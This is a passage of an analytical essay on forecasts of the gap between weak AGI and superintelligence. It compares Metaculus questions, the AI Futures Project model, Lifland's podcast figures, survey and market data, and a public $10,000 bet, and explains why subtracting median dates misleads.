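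With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. This judgement lowered the median from more than three years to less than three.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model to predict somewhat slower progress, because a company must train a new AI before it benefits from better software. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, thought that automated chip research would make waits of more than five years for an AI at the level of top experts "quite unlikely". Metaculus users are less sure about superintelligence, and a smooth curve through their October 2026 quartiles gives about a 36% chance of a wait of more than five years.

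### How the milestones compare

The AI Futures Project measures from a more advanced starting point than Metaculus does. It starts from an automated coder that can replace the programmers at a leading AI company, while Metaculus starts from weak AGI, which has to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy. This definition suggests that weak AGI will come before the automated coder, though technicalities could delay it. If it does come first, the AI Futures interval should be shorter.

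The AI Futures Project requires a superintelligence to exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Metaculus requires an AI only to match the best humans, but at physical tasks too, including professional sport. The AI Futures definition also gives the system three months to prepare for a job, compared with seven days on Metaculus. The higher cognitive standard makes the AI Futures interval longer, while the lack of physical tasks and the longer preparation time make it shorter.

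Since August 2026 the AI Futures forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus users forecast what will actually happen, so they must allow for government restrictions and voluntary pauses. That should make the gap they forecast longer, unless most of the delay comes before weak AGI.

### One forecaster with two gaps

Lifland gave his figures in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety that came out in August 2026, though he seems to have recorded it some months earlier. They are close to the stated gap:

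| | Lifland, automated coder to superintelligence | Metaculus, weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of under one year | 30% | about 31% |
| Median | 2 years | 28.1 months |
| Chance of under three years | 60% | about 55% |
| Upper end | 20% chance of more than about 10 years | 25% chance of more than 117 months |

The two Metaculus percentages come from the same smooth curve. The forecasts resemble each other closely, partly because they start from different milestones. If Lifland expects weak AGI a year before the automated coder, his forecast of the wait from weak AGI would be about three years, which is closer to the implied gap of 38 months.

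His median dates were 2032 for the automated coder and 2036 for superintelligence, four years apart, but his median forecast for the wait between them was only two years. His dates also implied a longer wait than he forecast for an earlier milestone, an AI at least as good as the top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. His median dates for it and for the automated coder were three years apart, but his median wait was 1.25 years. He warned listeners not to subtract the dates, and said the difference came from "adding two long-tail distributions".

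A small example shows how this works. Suppose the automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and whichever it is, superintelligence is equally likely to follow one, two or eight years later:

| Automated coder | Superintelligence after 1 year | After 2 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2036 |
| 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 2040 | 2041 | 2042 | 2048 |

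The median date for the automated coder is 2032 and the median wait is two years, which add up to 2034, but the median of the nine possible dates for superintelligence is 2036. The median is later than the sum because either a late coder or a long wait is enough to make superintelligence late, while an early date requires both an early coder and a short wait.

Metaculus forecasts are skewed in the same way, so the same reasoning can be tried on them. If the length of the wait doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives, fitting smooth curves through the October 2026 quartiles gives a median date for superintelligence in the autumn of 2031, about 49 months after the median for weak AGI. That is almost a year after the median for general AI, which is a sensible order. Adding 28.1 months to the weak-AGI median gave January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI.

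The calculation gives a gap of about 64 months for October 2025, when the implied gap was 68 months and the stated gap was 33. That is about four months shorter than the implied gap, while the stated gap was 35 months shorter.

Much therefore depends on whether an early weak AGI makes a short wait more likely. If earlier arrivals always came with shorter waits, the medians would add exactly, and the median date for superintelligence would again be January 2030. In the AI Futures model, earlier arrivals do tend to come with faster progress. By the measure b, 17% of all its simulations were at least as fast as the *AI 2027* model's median settings, compared with 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027.

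Daniel Kokotajlo, who works with Lifland on the model, is not sure this link is right. He partly expects a late transition to be extremely fast, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. If it would be, people who hold all three Metaculus forecasts have a better reason than the quirks of the weak-AGI tests. But nobody knows how many Metaculus users reason this way.

Lifland's direct forecast of the length of time is close to the gap forecast directly on Metaculus, but the gap between his separate dates is longer than the one implied by the Metaculus dates. His forecasts therefore don't settle which Metaculus figure is right. They do make it less likely that the Metaculus mismatch is simply a mistake, because they show that one careful person can hold both views.

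### Surveys and markets

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, shows that subtracting one forecast date from another can give a very misleading gap. In the 2023 round, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should follow the first fairly soon. Few of the researchers can have meant that it would come 69 years later.

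The survey also asked about dates in two ways. Some researchers gave the probability of a milestone by a given year, and others gave the year by which it would reach a given probability. According to the AI Futures Project, the choice of format had a huge effect on the answers. This is as much a reason for caution about the Metaculus date questions as about the gap question, since the format of each influences the forecasts people give.

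Manifold has a market on whether six months or less will separate AGI from superintelligence. Its users vote each month on whether "weak" AGI exists, and vote separately on superintelligence. The interval is measured from when a majority votes yes on weak AGI to when a majority votes yes on superintelligence. Neither poll defines its term, except that the system need not manipulate the physical world.

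The finishing point is probably easier to reach than the one on Metaculus because it includes no physical tasks. The starting point is harder to place. When the market opened, a third of voters already thought that weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025, far earlier than the Metaculus forecast. An early start would lengthen the interval.

The Manifold market's dates for AGI and superintelligence also depend on opinion, so a run of impressive product launches could shorten the measured gap without any change in the technology. The market resolves yes even if voters recognise superintelligence before AGI. The smooth curve gives about a 20% chance of a gap of six months or less on the Metaculus definitions, but a higher or lower Manifold price would be little evidence of whether Metaculus users are right.

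### Ten thousand dollars on the definition

In January 2025 Grilo offered to bet $10,000 against superintelligence by the end of 2028. He would pay if the gap question resolved unambiguously by then, and the other side would pay him in January 2029 if it had not. Both sums would rise with US inflation. The bet used only the gap question's definition of superintelligence, so it was about the date of superintelligence, for which Metaculus has no question.

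By Metaculus's forecasts, the bet's terms favoured Grilo. The medians from around that time, December 2026 for weak AGI and 42 months for the gap, add up to mid-2030. He said the bet suited only people whose median date was the end of 2028 or earlier, and he was willing to agree on a later deadline.

A commenter called Pivocajs objected that many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to be a disaster. If they win, they may be dead, and if they lose, they have to pay. Grilo replied that a later deadline could make up for this. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of winning but only an 80% chance of being paid after a win, and would certainly pay after a loss. Their expected profit is:

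0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08

or 8% of the stake. With a 50% chance of winning, they would expect to lose 10% of it. Grilo conceded that no deadline would work for someone pessimistic enough about being paid.

Pivocajs suggested that Grilo pay first and get his money back with a bonus in 2029 if the world still existed. Grilo had already made a bet of that kind, probably the one described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. In that bet, he put up €10,000 in 2024 and was to receive €20,000 if humanity survived 2027. Allowing for 5% growth a year, he needed to expect at least 60% of that repayment for the bet to be worthwhile.

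OscarD objected that someone who expects superintelligence soon may do more good by donating now than by winning money in 2029. Grilo answered that donors ought to move money from the years when it does less good to the years when it does more, until the difference disappears. But OscarD thought the largest funder of AI safety work lacked the staff to spend money that efficiently, so smaller donors could still find unusually good uses for it now.

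Another commenter, Yanni Kyriacos, asked why anyone would risk $10,000 this way when they could donate it. Grilo said that a bet moves money from the loser's preferred charities to the winner's, so anyone who thinks they are likely to win and that their own causes do more good should want to take it.

Grilo had asked several prominent people who worry about AI to bet, without success, and suspected that they didn't really believe in short timelines. Their refusals don't show this, because the objections about survival and the value of money today apply most strongly to people who do believe in short timelines. For the same reason, the refusals are poor evidence that superintelligence is far off or that the gap forecast is too short.

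### Which figure to trust

The best argument for the gap question is that users directly forecast what people want to know, the time from AGI to superintelligence, so nobody has to subtract one median from another. One objection is that few people answer it carefully. It had 51 comments in October 2026, compared with 682 on the weak-AGI question and 670 on the general-AI question, and a few newcomers can move its median by months. Users may also be measuring the time from different starting events.

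The date questions have far more forecasters and discussion than the question that asks for the gap directly, so mistakes are more likely to be noticed and news affects the forecasts sooner. But forecasters enter the two dates separately and never enter the difference between them, so nobody checks it. Having more forecasters doesn't solve this, nor does it make the general-AI date a forecast of superintelligence.

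The gap question is the better source for the length of the transition because its forecasters, though fewer, predict that length directly. The difference between two median dates can be far from the median wait, as Lifland's figures show. The date questions are better for estimating when each kind of AGI will arrive.

### What to quote

Metaculus forecasts of the speed of the transition are best cited with the range as well as the median. Grilo quoted Tom Adamczewski's analysis of the expert survey when offering his bet. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on a forecast instead of a single year, so that readers can see how uncertain it is. For example, a report could say that in October 2026, Metaculus users gave even odds that superintelligence would follow the first weakly general AI within 28 months, and a one-in-four chance that it would take nearly ten years or longer.

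The word "weakly" has to stay, because readers who see only "AGI" may start counting the time to superintelligence from too late a date. I would also include the number of forecasters, 357.

The 38 months between the two AGI dates is not a forecast of the time from AGI to superintelligence. Metaculus has no forecast of the date of superintelligence. The earliest median date its users could consistently hold for it is November 2030, their median for general AI. Any citation also needs the date of the reading, because the median wait once fell by a year in eight months.
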